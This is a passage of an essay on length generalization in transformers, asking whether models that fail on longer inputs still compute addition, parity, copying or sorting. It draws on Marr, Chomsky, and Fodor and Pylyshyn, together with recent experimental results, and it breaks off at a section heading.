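# Do Transformers That Fail on Longer Inputs Compute Addition, Parity, Copying and Sorting?

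## What the length tests measure, and what it means to compute a function

Today's large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Researchers also train small transformers on single, exactly defined tasks, such as adding two numbers or sorting a list. These tasks suit experiments because a program can generate any number of examples and each answer is either right or wrong. Researchers have repeatedly found that a model trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits almost without error starts to fail when the numbers are a little longer. Such a model lacks length generalization, the ability to give correct answers on inputs longer than any in its training data.

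Researchers disagree about what the failure shows. Some conclude that the model never computed addition. Others compare the model to a pocket calculator, which adds correctly until its display runs out of digits. Still others doubt that any record of right and wrong answers could show which view is right.

### From tokens to an answer

A transformer works on tokens. In language models, a token is a word or part of a word (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*). In arithmetic experiments, it is usually a single digit or sign, so "49+07=" is six tokens. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and then revises these vectors in a stack of layers.

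Within a layer, a step called attention lets each position use information from others. For position $i$, the layer computes a score for every position $j$ that $i$ can draw on, converts the scores into positive weights $w_{ij}$ that sum to one, and forms the weighted average $\sum_j w_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is a vector computed from the token at $j$. If the model is about to output the units digit of 49+07, helpful weights would be mostly on the 9 and the 7, say 0.48 on each, with the remaining 0.04 spread over the other tokens. A small network then processes the result at each position separately and passes it to the next layer. The number of layers is fixed, so a 400-digit sum goes through as many as a 4-digit one, and the weights still sum to one however many tokens there are.

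Attention takes an average, which does not depend on order, so without a position encoding a transformer would treat "49" and "94" alike. The position encoding marks each token's place in the sequence, and there are several designs.

The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The model outputs one token, adds it to the input and runs again, until it outputs a token that marks the end. A single pass is one run of the input through the layers, with no intermediate results written down. A model can also output written steps before its answer, such as the carries in a long sum, and use them as input. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the correct next token more probable.

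### The tasks and the test

Four tasks recur in this literature.

- Addition: the input is two numbers, the output their sum. In binary, 1011 + 0110 gives 10001 (11 + 6 = 17).
- Parity: the input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the output states whether the number of 1s is odd or even. For 0 1 1 0 1 the answer is "odd".
- Copying: the output repeats the input, so that a b a c gives a b a c.
- Sorting: the output puts the input in order, so that 3 1 2 1 gives 1 1 2 3.

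None of these rules limits the size of the input. The usual experiment trains a model on inputs up to some length $n$ and tests it on longer ones. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), for instance, the models are trained on problems of length below 20 and tested on lengths 20 to 60. Its score is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every symbol is right, including the end marker. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained on lengths 1 to 40 and tested on 41 to 500, with a more lenient score, the share of individual symbols that the model got right.

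Exact match, the share of answers that are entirely right, falls with length even if a model's accuracy per symbol stays the same. A model that gets each symbol right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets a 100-symbol answer entirely right only about 37% of the time. For addition, *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) reports 94% accuracy on tokens but only 76% on whole answers. A systematic search for errors then found a wrong answer at an input length of four tokens. Researchers who describe a model as correct up to $n$ are usually estimating from a sample.

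On parity, copying and addition, models typically score near the maximum up to the training length and drop towards guessing beyond it. The outcome varies with the task, as *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* notes, and with the model's design. For example, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports models that reached about two to three times the training length on multiplication and on sums of several numbers.

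Delétang and colleagues took the best result across ten training runs and five ways of encoding position. Their transformers got 52.0% of symbols right on parity, 52.8% on a copying task (write the input twice) and 54.3% on binary addition, where guessing yields 50%. On sorting they reached 91.9%, where guessing yields 20%. The sorting task used only a few distinct symbols, so a model could solve it by counting how often each occurs. The order of the input doesn't affect the answer in sorting, but this doesn't by itself explain the higher score, because order doesn't affect parity either.

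Length in these tests means the length of the written input, not the size of the numbers. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a one-layer transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, in the form 49+07=056. (OOD, or "out of distribution", means unlike the training data.) The model got 92% of these sums exactly right, but only 0.08% when each number was written with an extra zero in front, as in 049+007=0056. The numbers were no larger, and every combination of two digits and a carry had occurred in training. So at least some of the failures that length tests measure are not caused by larger numbers or by digit combinations missing from training.

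### An early study of large models

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that model size made little difference to how well models handled parity on lengths they weren't trained on. They used four sizes of LaMDA, a Google language model of the time, from 244 million to 64 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They trained the models further on parity, with strings of 10 to 21 bits according to the main text and 3 to 20 according to the appendix, and tested them on 3 to 40 bits. All four models did well in the trained range and failed in much the same way outside it.

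In a variant of the experiment, Anil and colleagues fixed every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones, from 10 to 20 in training and from 1 to 30 in testing, so no position was new to the model. Accuracy still fell from 100% inside the trained range of ones to chance outside it, where the models tended to answer according to whether the string had more ones or more zeros. Anil and colleagues suspect that the models count the ones and apply thresholds to the count, rather than going through the string bit by bit and keeping track of odd and even. That would explain the failure, because thresholds learned for counts of 10 to 20 don't determine the answer for counts outside that range.

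They also found that two runs with the same architecture and data, and roughly the same error inside the training range, could differ widely beyond it because of settings such as the learning rate. Written steps helped only under some conditions. Training on worked solutions did not fix the failure. But when the researchers put a few short worked examples into the prompt of a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA, with parity recast as a story about people who flip a coin or leave it alone, the model's accuracy stayed well above chance for as many as 20 flips.

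The models in this study are long obsolete, but researchers still draw the same inference from such failures. Anil and colleagues looked back at earlier results on arithmetic, where larger models did better but did not handle inputs of arbitrary length, and concluded that models "fail to learn the general algorithms".

### What a device computes, and how

That conclusion is about algorithms, and a device can lack a particular algorithm and still compute the function that the algorithm computes. Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who worked on vision, used the example of a supermarket cash register to distinguish three levels at which one can explain a device that processes information.

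The first level concerns what the register computes and why. It computes addition, a mapping from pairs of numbers to single numbers, because shoppers expect a bill to meet certain conditions: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not affect the total, paying for them in two piles does not affect it either, and returning an item cancels its price. Only addition meets all these conditions. The second level concerns how the register computes it, which includes a way of writing numbers (Arabic numerals, say) and an algorithm (add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds 9). The third level is the hardware that carries out the algorithm, which may be the register's circuits or a child with a pencil. Marr took the register to compute addition even though every actual register has a largest total it can show and the shoppers' conditions include no such limit.

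At the first level, a function is just a set of input-output pairs, so two procedures that yield the same pairs compute the same function. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) uses sorting as its example. Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, while merge sort splits the list, sorts the halves and interleaves them. The sorted lists alone don't show which one ran. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports an example in trained networks.

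Errors can help identify which procedure a system uses. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits. He relied on such evidence in his own work on stereo vision, where experiments on human perception persuaded him that the brain did not use his first algorithm and did use roughly his second. His account of what the visual system computes stayed the same. So a peculiar pattern of failure may be evidence against one procedure and still leave open which function the system computes.

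Egan, in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and Neural Mechanisms*, defines what it takes for a physical system to compute addition. There must be a mapping from its physical states to numbers such that, whenever the system goes into the state for $n$ and then the state for $m$, this causes it to go into the state for $n+m$. A calculator meets this condition for sums that fit its display. No device with finitely many states meets it for all the natural numbers, so on a strict reading, no machine computes addition, and anyone who still wants to say that calculators add has to make some allowance for their limits.

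The complaint "the model did not learn addition" can thus be about either the function or the procedure. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, describe a similar confusion about a game-playing network that, according to critics, does not really know what a paddle or a ball is. The critics may mean that the network had the wrong goal or that its design cannot represent objects, and these criticisms need different replies. The dispute over longer inputs is primarily about function-level ascriptions, which are claims about which input-output function a system computes, not about how it computes it.

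### Addition, and addition up to n digits

Written as sets of pairs, addition and its restricted version are

$$\text{add} = \{\,((x,y),\,x+y) : x,y \in \mathbb{N}\,\}$$

$$\text{add}_n = \{\,((x,y),\,x+y) : x,y < 10^n\,\}$$

The second function, $\text{add}_n$, is defined only for numbers of at most $n$ digits. Every input-output pair in $\text{add}_n$ is also in $\text{add}$. If a model gives the right answer for every two numbers of up to $n$ digits, its answers over that range are exactly $\text{add}_n$, so they are consistent with both functions.

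More testing within the range cannot distinguish $\text{add}$ from $\text{add}_n$. For $n = 2$, a model that gets all 10,000 pairs right still fits both functions. For $n = 40$, there are $10^{80}$ pairs, too many to check. Success on longer inputs doesn't fully settle the question either, because a model that passes at every length up to 500 fits both $\text{add}$ and $\text{add}_{500}$. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that any maximum test length makes the task finite in theory, but they still count success far beyond the training length as strong evidence that a model has learned the correct algorithm.

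The two ascriptions differ in what they predict. As Egan points out, a theorist who specifies a function by giving an algorithm for it can predict a device's output well beyond the observed data. "This model computes addition" predicts the output for every 41-digit sum, while "This model computes $\text{add}_{40}$" predicts none of these outputs, so a wrong 41-digit answer counts against only the first claim. That is a weak reason to prefer the second, because $\text{add}_{39}$ also fits the record and predicts even less.

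Another candidate is a function that agrees with addition up to 40 digits and then takes whatever values the model happens to produce, since the model does output something when given 41-digit numbers. The philosopher Saul Kripke's "quus" is a famous function of this type. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) shows that such a rival is easy to build, although its learners are small controllers, not transformers. Some of them, trained on worked binary additions of at most three digits, correctly added two 5,000-digit numbers. The paper also constructs spurious controllers that reproduce every training example. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) proves a general version. If a learner's answers depend on a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs grow, such as a position or a count, then for any training size there is another learner that acts identically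 in every situation the training inputs produce but gives a different answer on some longer input.

Knowing what kind of system is being tested can narrow down which function it computes. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two fixed-precision transformers, which store each number in a fixed number of bits, agree exactly on all inputs up to a certain length $C$, they agree on every input. So if one transformer in the class adds correctly at every length, any other that matches it on all inputs up to $C$ does too. This argument assumes that such a perfect adder exists in the class, and it requires agreement on every input up to $C$, which a sample of test questions does not establish.

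### The disputed inference

Many papers infer what a model learned directly from its failure on longer inputs. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) treats such failure as a sign that the model has not learned the underlying algorithm, and quotes earlier work by Cho and others that models "may not genuinely understand the task solving algorithm". Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) give more of the reasoning in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. Extra digits change the size of the input but not the rule, so a system that had the rule should keep working, or get worse gradually for reasons such as memory or numerical precision, whereas the models they examined collapse past the training length.

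Put as an argument about functions, the inference runs:

1. Any system that computes a function *f* answers correctly on all of *f*'s domain, or would do so but for a resource limit (a bound on memory, time, precision or attention).
2. The model fails on inputs longer than *n*.
3. No resource limit explains the failure.
4. So the model does not compute *f*.

The conclusion follows if *f* is addition, whose domain includes numbers of every length, but not if *f* is $\text{add}_n$, because the inputs on which the model fails lie outside the domain of $\text{add}_n$. Someone can therefore accept (4) for addition and still say that the model computes $\text{add}_n$. Some of the disagreement about pocket calculators is probably only about which of these two functions people mean by "adding".

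The second half of premise (1) rests on the distinction between competence, what a system's knowledge or procedure would yield, and performance, what the system does under its actual conditions. Ku and colleagues carry this distinction over from cognitive science to language models. Without the second half, no person or machine would compute addition. The premise is still fairly demanding. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a symbolic rule can be the right account of what a network computes even where the network only approximates the rule. On that looser standard, a few errors that the premise doesn't excuse would not matter, but wholesale failure from length $n+1$ onwards would be hard to count as approximation on any standard.

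Premise (2) is an empirical claim, and it is plainly true of many models. Most of the dispute concerns (3). Researchers already excuse some failures as the result of limited resources. For example, Delétang and colleagues attributed slight declines at great lengths, in networks they counted as successful, to an accumulation of small numerical inaccuracies. The excuse holds exactly for a machine that He and Wu describe, whose learned rule is separate from the memory that sets its range. The machine makes errors beyond that range, but when the researchers enlarged its memory after training, a rule learned on strings of at most five symbols reversed a string of a million symbols without a mistake. A transformer's rule and memory are not so neatly separated, so it is much harder to say what it would mean to enlarge only the memory.

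Those who hold that the model never learned addition accept (1), (2) and (3), and so (4). Those who see only a limit on resources accept (1) and (2) but deny (3). They think the model has what it needs to add longer numbers, but something such as coarse precision or thinly spread attention gets in the way. Those who think behaviour cannot settle the matter accept (2) and can grant (1), but they hold that no collection of answers could establish or refute (3). Attributing a wrong digit to a limit requires a view about which function the model would have computed without the limit, and the answers up to $n$ fit more than one function.

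## The view that failure on longer inputs shows the function was never learned

A pocket calculator that cannot display a nine-digit total still adds. Anyone who says that a model never learned addition has to explain why a similar limit doesn't account for the model's failures on longer sums. The usual answer appeals to how accuracy falls as the sums get longer.

### The argument from sudden collapse

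Barman and colleagues excuse a gradual decline in accuracy as inputs get longer, but they take a collapse just past the training length to show that the model has learned regularities that hold only within the range of its training data. They develop this argument from Kripke's puzzle about rules, though the argument doesn't depend on the puzzle.

A system that used the right rule but got one digit in 200 wrong at random would get about 93% of 15-digit answers entirely right, and about 92% of 17-digit answers. In one model, Barman and colleagues measured a fall from 94% on numbers of up to 15 digits to 0.1% on numbers of 16 and 17 digits, which random errors at a constant rate cannot explain.

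*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A model succeeds only if its output equals the true function's output for every input at every length, so a single wrong answer counts as failure. Because addition has no exceptions, Wei argues that a model that is right 95% of the time has learned a statistical pattern that happens to agree with addition on most training examples, and is "completely failing to understand addition". Wei compares the model with a child, who can apply the rule to numbers of any length after learning it and does not occasionally make 2 + 2 equal 5.

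Some trained systems do keep working on longer inputs. Wei trained a network with 99 parameters on 16-bit binary sums, and it then added million-bit numbers without error. The network is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all apply the same small rule to themselves and their neighbours until nothing changes. After each step, the program rounds every cell to a definite symbol, which keeps small numerical errors from building up. A random million-bit sum took 22 steps. Adding 1 to a string of a million 1s took 1,000,001 steps because the carry had to travel the whole length. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) also reports perfect accuracy, up to the limits of its tests, from learners trained on numbers of at most five digits.

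So a system trained on short inputs doesn't have to fail on longer ones. But these systems had help that transformers in the usual length test don't get, which made their problem easier than learning from finished sums alone. Wei trained the automaton on the correct result of each step, and its design guarantees that the same rule applies at every position. The learners in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* could also observe intermediate steps.

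### Addition just past the training length

Barman and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on 50,000 sums each. They then measured exact match on numbers up to the training length $n$, one or two digits longer, and three or four digits longer. The table gives results for five of the models, averaged over three training runs. "Plain" means ordinary text, and the other versions are remedies.

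| Model | $n$ | Version | Up to $n$ digits | $n+1$ or $n+2$ | $n+3$ or $n+4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 | Plain | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | | Column decoder | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | Plain | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| | | Column decoder | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | Plain | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| | | Number features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | Plain | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
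| | | Number features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| | | Abacus positions | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | Plain | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| | | Number features | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

The plain versions of SmolLM, Llama and Lucie fit the argument well, since their accuracy was high up to $n$ and collapsed within two more digits. The plain GPT-2 is a poor fit because it got fewer than a third of the sums right even inside the training range, so its zero accuracy beyond that range was not a drop from high accuracy. OPT-125M did much the same, and the plain Qwen3-0.6B also made many errors within the training range.

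Three of the six remedies appear in the table. The column decoder replaces each number in the prompt with a vector computed from its value, and a separate output network receives the digits already lined up in columns. The number features keep the text but add a vector for each number's value to each of its tokens, and extra training goals push the model to represent features such as carries and the answer's length. Abacus positions label each digit with its column. All three improved accuracy on slightly longer numbers, but none kept it high at $n+3$ and $n+4$.

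Barman and colleagues tried the other three remedies on a different task, deciding whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. They told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to start from "true", go through the sequence from left to right, and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. This helped on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. They also trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of up to 40 numbers and tested them on up to 100. When the training data included the verdict so far after each number, accuracy still collapsed, but at longer lengths. It also collapsed with the last remedy, a different formula for turning attention scores into weights.

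Barman and colleagues interpret each remedy as adding structure that the training examples lack, and they think none settles how the rule continues. The Abacus result also fits a different explanation. Column labels don't show how to add or carry, as Barman and colleagues point out, yet the labels raised Qwen3-0.6B from 0% to 73% on numbers of 21 and 22 digits. If labels alone can do that, much of the original failure probably lay in finding the right digits rather than adding them. The researchers concede that longer numbers test both representing the numerals and applying the procedure, and that their experiments don't fully separate these abilities.

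They also tested whether a simple classifier could recover the last digit of the sum from a model's vectors. It succeeded only 12.7% of the time with the plain Llama-3.2-1B, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, and 84.8% of the time with the model that had the number features. That model's accuracy still collapsed on longer sums, so having the information inside the network was not enough for it to add them correctly.

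### When the prompt contains the rule

In another experiment, Barman and colleagues put a recursive procedure for addition in the prompt, so the models didn't have to infer it from examples. Each step adds the last digits of the two numbers and the carry, writes the last digit of the result in front of the answer so far, and removes the last digits from both numbers. For 95 + 17, the answer grows from 2 to 12, and the final carry makes it 112. The models had to write out every intermediate state and then the sum.

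Qwen3-32B, with its extended reasoning switched off, got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to zero over the same range. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit answers, only 24 came with a correct sequence of states, though an appendix mentions no correct execution, which is hard to reconcile with the 24. In one typical case, 55900 + 40560, the model wrote a 0 at every step and reached a final state that would have returned 100000, but it then gave the right answer, 96460. Across all its responses, it removed the last digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time but got the new carry right in only 49.4% of steps, about as often as it would have by always writing the same value.

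Qwen3-32B's decline is gradual, though. If the error rate per digit were constant, 90% accuracy on 5-digit sums would fall to $0.9^7$, or 48%, on 35-digit sums, which have seven times as many digits. The observed 39% is somewhat lower, but the drop is much smaller than the collapse in the table. By the researchers' criterion, a system that has the rule could decline this way.

The wrong intermediate states are strong evidence that the model did not follow the supplied procedure, even on short sums. But it gave the right total 90 times out of 100, so it must have reached most of those totals in some other way. The wrong states therefore don't count against the claim that the model computes addition.

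A similar gap between stating a rule and carrying it out appeared in word problems. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. When Barman and colleagues asked it to apply those 191 formulas to new quantities, it got 181 right with quantities of ordinary size and 90 right when the largest quantity had 13 digits.

### Errors at familiar lengths

Some evidence for this view does not involve longer inputs. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's answers depend on similar examples in its training data. Removing those examples should cause errors if the model relies on them, but should make little difference if it has learned the rule.

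The researchers took all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and removed a square block of 441, in which both numbers were close to 50. They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on the rest. GPT-2 answered correctly near the edges of the missing block but failed towards its middle. When they held out sums at random instead, it got all of them right, despite having fewer training examples. With a block half as wide, it no longer failed in the middle. Larger models of the time, including Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, also failed on sums inside missing blocks. None of the missing sums was longer than the training sums, so length cannot explain these errors.

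The evidence is weaker for models that write out their steps. The regions of sums they got wrong shrank to triangles that followed the carries. GPT-2 could do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, which requires adding 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, a step that appeared in none of the remaining training examples. Hu and colleagues also count this as case-based. But a pupil who knew the method and was missing one entry in the table of digit sums would make the same mistakes. Shintani tested a program that adds column by column using only the digit combinations found in the training data. It got every sum right when the held-out sums were chosen at random, and none right when the test withheld certain combinations of tens digits and carry.

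Hu and colleagues then tried to teach the rule directly by putting a short addition program in the prompt and training models to quote each line as they carried it out. After training on numbers of one to five digits, Llama-2-7B got 91% of nine-digit sums right, versus less than 40% with ordinary written steps. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training examples to stay above 95% at 12 digits. The models always chose the right line of the program but sometimes made mistakes carrying it out, such as deleting two digits from a list instead of one. The researchers compare this to people who copy a digit wrongly or forget to carry. So even researchers who think transformers normally lack the rule treat some failures on long sums as slips.

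In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested language models on adding numbers of up to 20 digits. They argued that a system that has learned the rule for addition should give the same total for A + B and B + A, still add correctly when new symbols replace the digits, and never do better on longer numbers than on shorter ones.

New symbols caused the largest drop in accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.8% of ordinary sums right, but only 7.5% after the researchers replaced the digits with letters, even though the prompt included a complete addition table for the letters and worked examples. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length before it answers, fell less, from 99.2% to 56.0%. These models could evidently add much better in familiar notation. That is a real limitation, but it concerns how a system represents numbers,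 much as a cash register built for Arabic numerals cannot add Roman ones.

Qwen2.5-7B got A + B right and B + A wrong for 7,442 of 50,000 pairs, or 15%. Its overall accuracy was 83%, so if its errors on the two orders were independent, this would happen in $0.83 \times 0.17$, or 14%, of pairs. The result therefore adds little to the fact that the model gets many sums wrong. It does count against the explanation that the sums simply had too many digits for the model, because the model would then fail on both orders.

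Yan and colleagues report that many models become less accurate on numbers of 4 to 6 digits and recover on numbers of 8 to 10. They infer that the models use different shortcuts at different lengths, since neither a calculator nor a tiring person gets more accurate as numbers get longer. But in their detailed figures, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B is closer to a steady decline, with only small rises, from 99% at one digit to 84% at eight, 79% at ten and 58% at twenty.

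### Whether people would pass

By Wei's standard, hardly anyone can add. In *Number perseveration in healthy subjects*, 230 of 300 participants gave the wrong answer to a serial addition whose correct total was 4,100, and 184 of them answered 5,000. Adults in *Arithmetic Proficiency Across Adulthood* averaged 89% correct on simple computations. *Reading numbers is hard, and the difficulty is a syntactic one* found that typical readers made errors 6.5% of the time even when reading numbers aloud, and only four of them made none.

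A defender of the strict standard could reply that these people know the rule but misapply it, and that most would find the mistake if they checked their work on paper. This is reasonable, but it relies on the distinction between competence and performance. If we apply that distinction to people, we should also consider it for models, so 95% accuracy cannot by itself prove that a model lacks the rule.

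Barman and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing for errors that grow with the difficulty of the task, as human errors often do. *Categorical and continuous* reports that people take longer and make considerably more mistakes when a sum needs a carry. Yan and colleagues likewise accept either constant accuracy, like a calculator's, or a steady decline, like a person's.

Some human errors are harder to excuse. The people who answered 5,000 made the same mistake on a single short task, and participants' memory span did not correlate significantly with whether they got the total right. Nobody concludes that these people compute some function other than addition, presumably because they add correctly in so many other situations. So we should consider what else a system can do, as well as how it fails.

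### Whether a sudden drop rules out a limit on resources

Limits on memory don't always produce gradual decline. A calculator with an eight-digit display is exactly right up to 99,999,999 and cannot show the next number, so its fixed storage produces a failure as abrupt as any in the table above. A person's memory might also fail abruptly. Someone who hears two 12-digit numbers once and has to add them without paper will almost certainly fail.

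A better argument is that the transformers failed just past their training length, whether that was 6, 15, 20 or 30 digits. A calculator's limit depends on its hardware, and doing short sums doesn't lower it. These were different models, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it would be an odd coincidence if each ran out of capacity where its training data stopped.

*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) makes a more controlled comparison. Its models learned addition with the digits in reverse order and failed beyond the training length. When they also trained on longer examples of related tasks, such as subtraction, they could add longer numbers too, often up to the length of the related task. Lack of capacity had therefore not caused the original failure. The models improved without training on any longer sums, which suggests they had lacked something not specific to addition, perhaps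 a general ability to handle longer inputs. This makes it harder to treat the original failure as proof that they had learned a wrong rule for adding.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, show how a correct rule can produce a fairly steep decline. They assume that attention is slightly off at each token and that these small errors add up over the input. The output stays correct until the total error crosses a threshold, and then a wrong token wins. Under their assumptions, accuracy on a task of length $c$ is

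$$a(c) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\;\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)$$

where $r$ measures the noise per token, $q$ is roughly the number of directions in which the output can go wrong, $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ its incomplete version. For $q = 2$ this simplifies to $1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. With $r = 0.001$, accuracy is above 99.9% at length 10, 92% at length 20 and 46% at length 40.

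The formula fitted most of Raju and Netrapalli's results from three large models on eight tasks. In several tasks, the prompt spelled out the algorithm, so the models didn't need to discover it. They conclude that small accumulated errors explain the decline in accuracy better than a breakdown of reasoning does. The fit shows that accuracy can stay near 100% and then fall quickly without any change in the rule the model follows, but a good fit with two adjustable parameters doesn't prove that accumulated errors are the cause.

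Still, the formula cannot account for the sharpest drops that Barman and colleagues found. With $q = 2$, a model that got 90% of 15-digit sums right would get about 83% of 17-digit sums right, not 0.1%. Results on ordinary addition, one of the eight tasks, also give some support to the view that models lack a single rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on this task varied so erratically with length that the formula did not fit at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different algorithms at different lengths. When they made it follow one explicit digit-by-digit procedure, its accuracy fitted the formula.

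Shintani found more direct evidence of a wrong rule, in a very small transformer. When a model adds two numbers below 100, the hundreds digit of the total is 1 if the tens column produces a carry and 0 otherwise. The model can therefore treat that digit as a carry marker and make no errors in training. Shintani trained the model on these sums in both two-digit and three-digit layouts so that the longer format was familiar. It still scored close to zero on true three-digit sums, and in the hundreds place it strongly favored the digit that would mark a carry over the correct one. Training on more copies of the old examples did not remove this preference, but training on new examples aimed at the hundreds digit reversed it.

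In this case, the model had learned a rule that agrees with addition on the training range but differs from it outside that range. The evidence for this rule was the particular digit the model preferred and the training that changed that preference. The near-zero score was not enough to identify the rule, because an unfamiliar layout alone can produce such a score.

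## The view that failure shows only a limit on resources

A mechanical adding machine with eight number wheels cannot show a ninth digit. When someone uses it to add 87,654,321 and 45,678,912, it shows 33,333,233 instead of 133,333,233, an error of a hundred million. Yet hardly anyone would say that the machine was computing something other than addition, because all eight digits it shows are right and it has no wheel for the missing 1.

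The way the machine works supports this judgement. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the digits in column $i$, counted from the right, and let $c_i$ be the carry into that column. The digit shown, $s_i$, and the next carry are

$$s_i = (a_i+b_i+c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i+b_i+c_i \ge 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where "mod 10" means the last digit of the number before it. This rule has 200 cases (ten digits, ten digits and two possible carries), and nothing in it limits the number of columns. Only the number of wheels does that. A machine that instead stored the total of every two numbers of up to eight digits would need $10^{16}$ entries. To handle nine digits it would need $10^{18}$, and 99% of them would be new. So it is reasonable to say that the machine with wheels computes $\text{add}$ as far as its wheels allow, while the stored table computes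 only $\text{add}_8$.

Some researchers suspect that when a transformer fails on long sums, it has the rule for addition but lacks the resources to apply it to inputs of that length.

### Arithmetic in the head

This argument comes from linguistics. English has no longest sentence, but every speaker has a limited memory. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) therefore separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that language in actual situations. One of his examples contains the phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", which means that the students recognized a boy and the boy pointed out a man. Most people can't follow the phrase at first hearing, though it obeys the same rules as easier ones.

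Chomsky also explained why he didn't write the limit into the grammar. No particular rule is responsible for such phrases, and a cap on how often a speaker may apply a rule wouldn't exclude them, because several different rules applied once each can cause the same difficulty. The difficulty depends on the overall shape of the sentence, which suggests that it comes from how people process sentences. This reasoning helps less with addition, because a cap of 40 digits is easy to state. We therefore can't dismiss $\text{add}_{40}$ as an awkward description, as Chomsky could dismiss a grammar with a built-in limit.

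Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, pointed out that someone who knows the rules of arithmetic perfectly may still get many calculations wrong in their head. They imagined two devices. Device F contains the rules of arithmetic but has working space for only some calculations. Device F\* is designed for only those calculations. The two devices give the same answers as long as conditions stay the same. But with extra memory aids, F can do more calculations without further instruction, whereas F\* needs a new design. Miller and Chomsky concluded that only devices like F are useful as models of people, because people improve when they get such aids.

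An experimenter can sometimes distinguish a device that computes $\text{add}$ from one that computes $\text{add}_n$ by providing more resources, because the two devices would then behave differently. No further testing within the range can distinguish them.

Miller and Chomsky also gave an exact version for grammar. Their procedure takes a grammar of a certain kind and a number $m$, which measures working space, and produces a device that can analyse sentences with up to $m$ levels of nesting. The device fails only on sentences with deeper nesting, so it can analyse a very long sentence that has little nesting. With a larger $m$, the same grammar yields a device that can analyse more deeply nested sentences.

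### Fodor and Pylyshyn on paper and tape

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) used this reasoning against the neural networks of the 1980s. Their argument concerned productivity, the capacity to produce and understand unboundedly many thoughts or sentences. They held that knowing a language supports unboundedly many sentences, much as knowing addition supports unboundedly many sums, although nobody will ever process more than a finite number of either.

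They admitted that no argument in advance can force anyone to accept this idealization, and that it can be justified only by leading to successful science. Their case for it was partly about method. A theorist who assumes an unbounded capacity can't explain it by a stored list of answers, and so has to describe a finite procedure separately from the memory and time a person has for carrying it out. They also pointed to evidence that people often do better when they have more time, stronger motivation, or a pencil and paper. Paper presumably adds to a person's working memory without changing what they know.

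Rumelhart and McClelland, who worked on neural networks, had doubted that people have any such capacity, because people are so bad at sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved." Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with the nursery rhyme "The House That Jack Built". It also puts clause after clause into one sentence, going from a dog to the cat it chased, then to the rat that the cat ate, and so on to the house, yet people understand it easily. So the trouble comes from nesting, which plausibly makes people hold several unfinished clauses in mind at once, rather than from repeating the rule.

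This explanation works only if memory can be separated from the procedure. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example is the Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of instructions. It can be given more tape without changing the table. They argued that neural networks lack this separation because the only way to give a network more memory is to add units, and new units change the connections, which are the network's program. They concluded that networks can't have productive capacities. If they are right, we can't excuse a network's failure on long sums as a shortage of memory, because adding memory would change its program.

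### Whether extra memory changes a transformer's program

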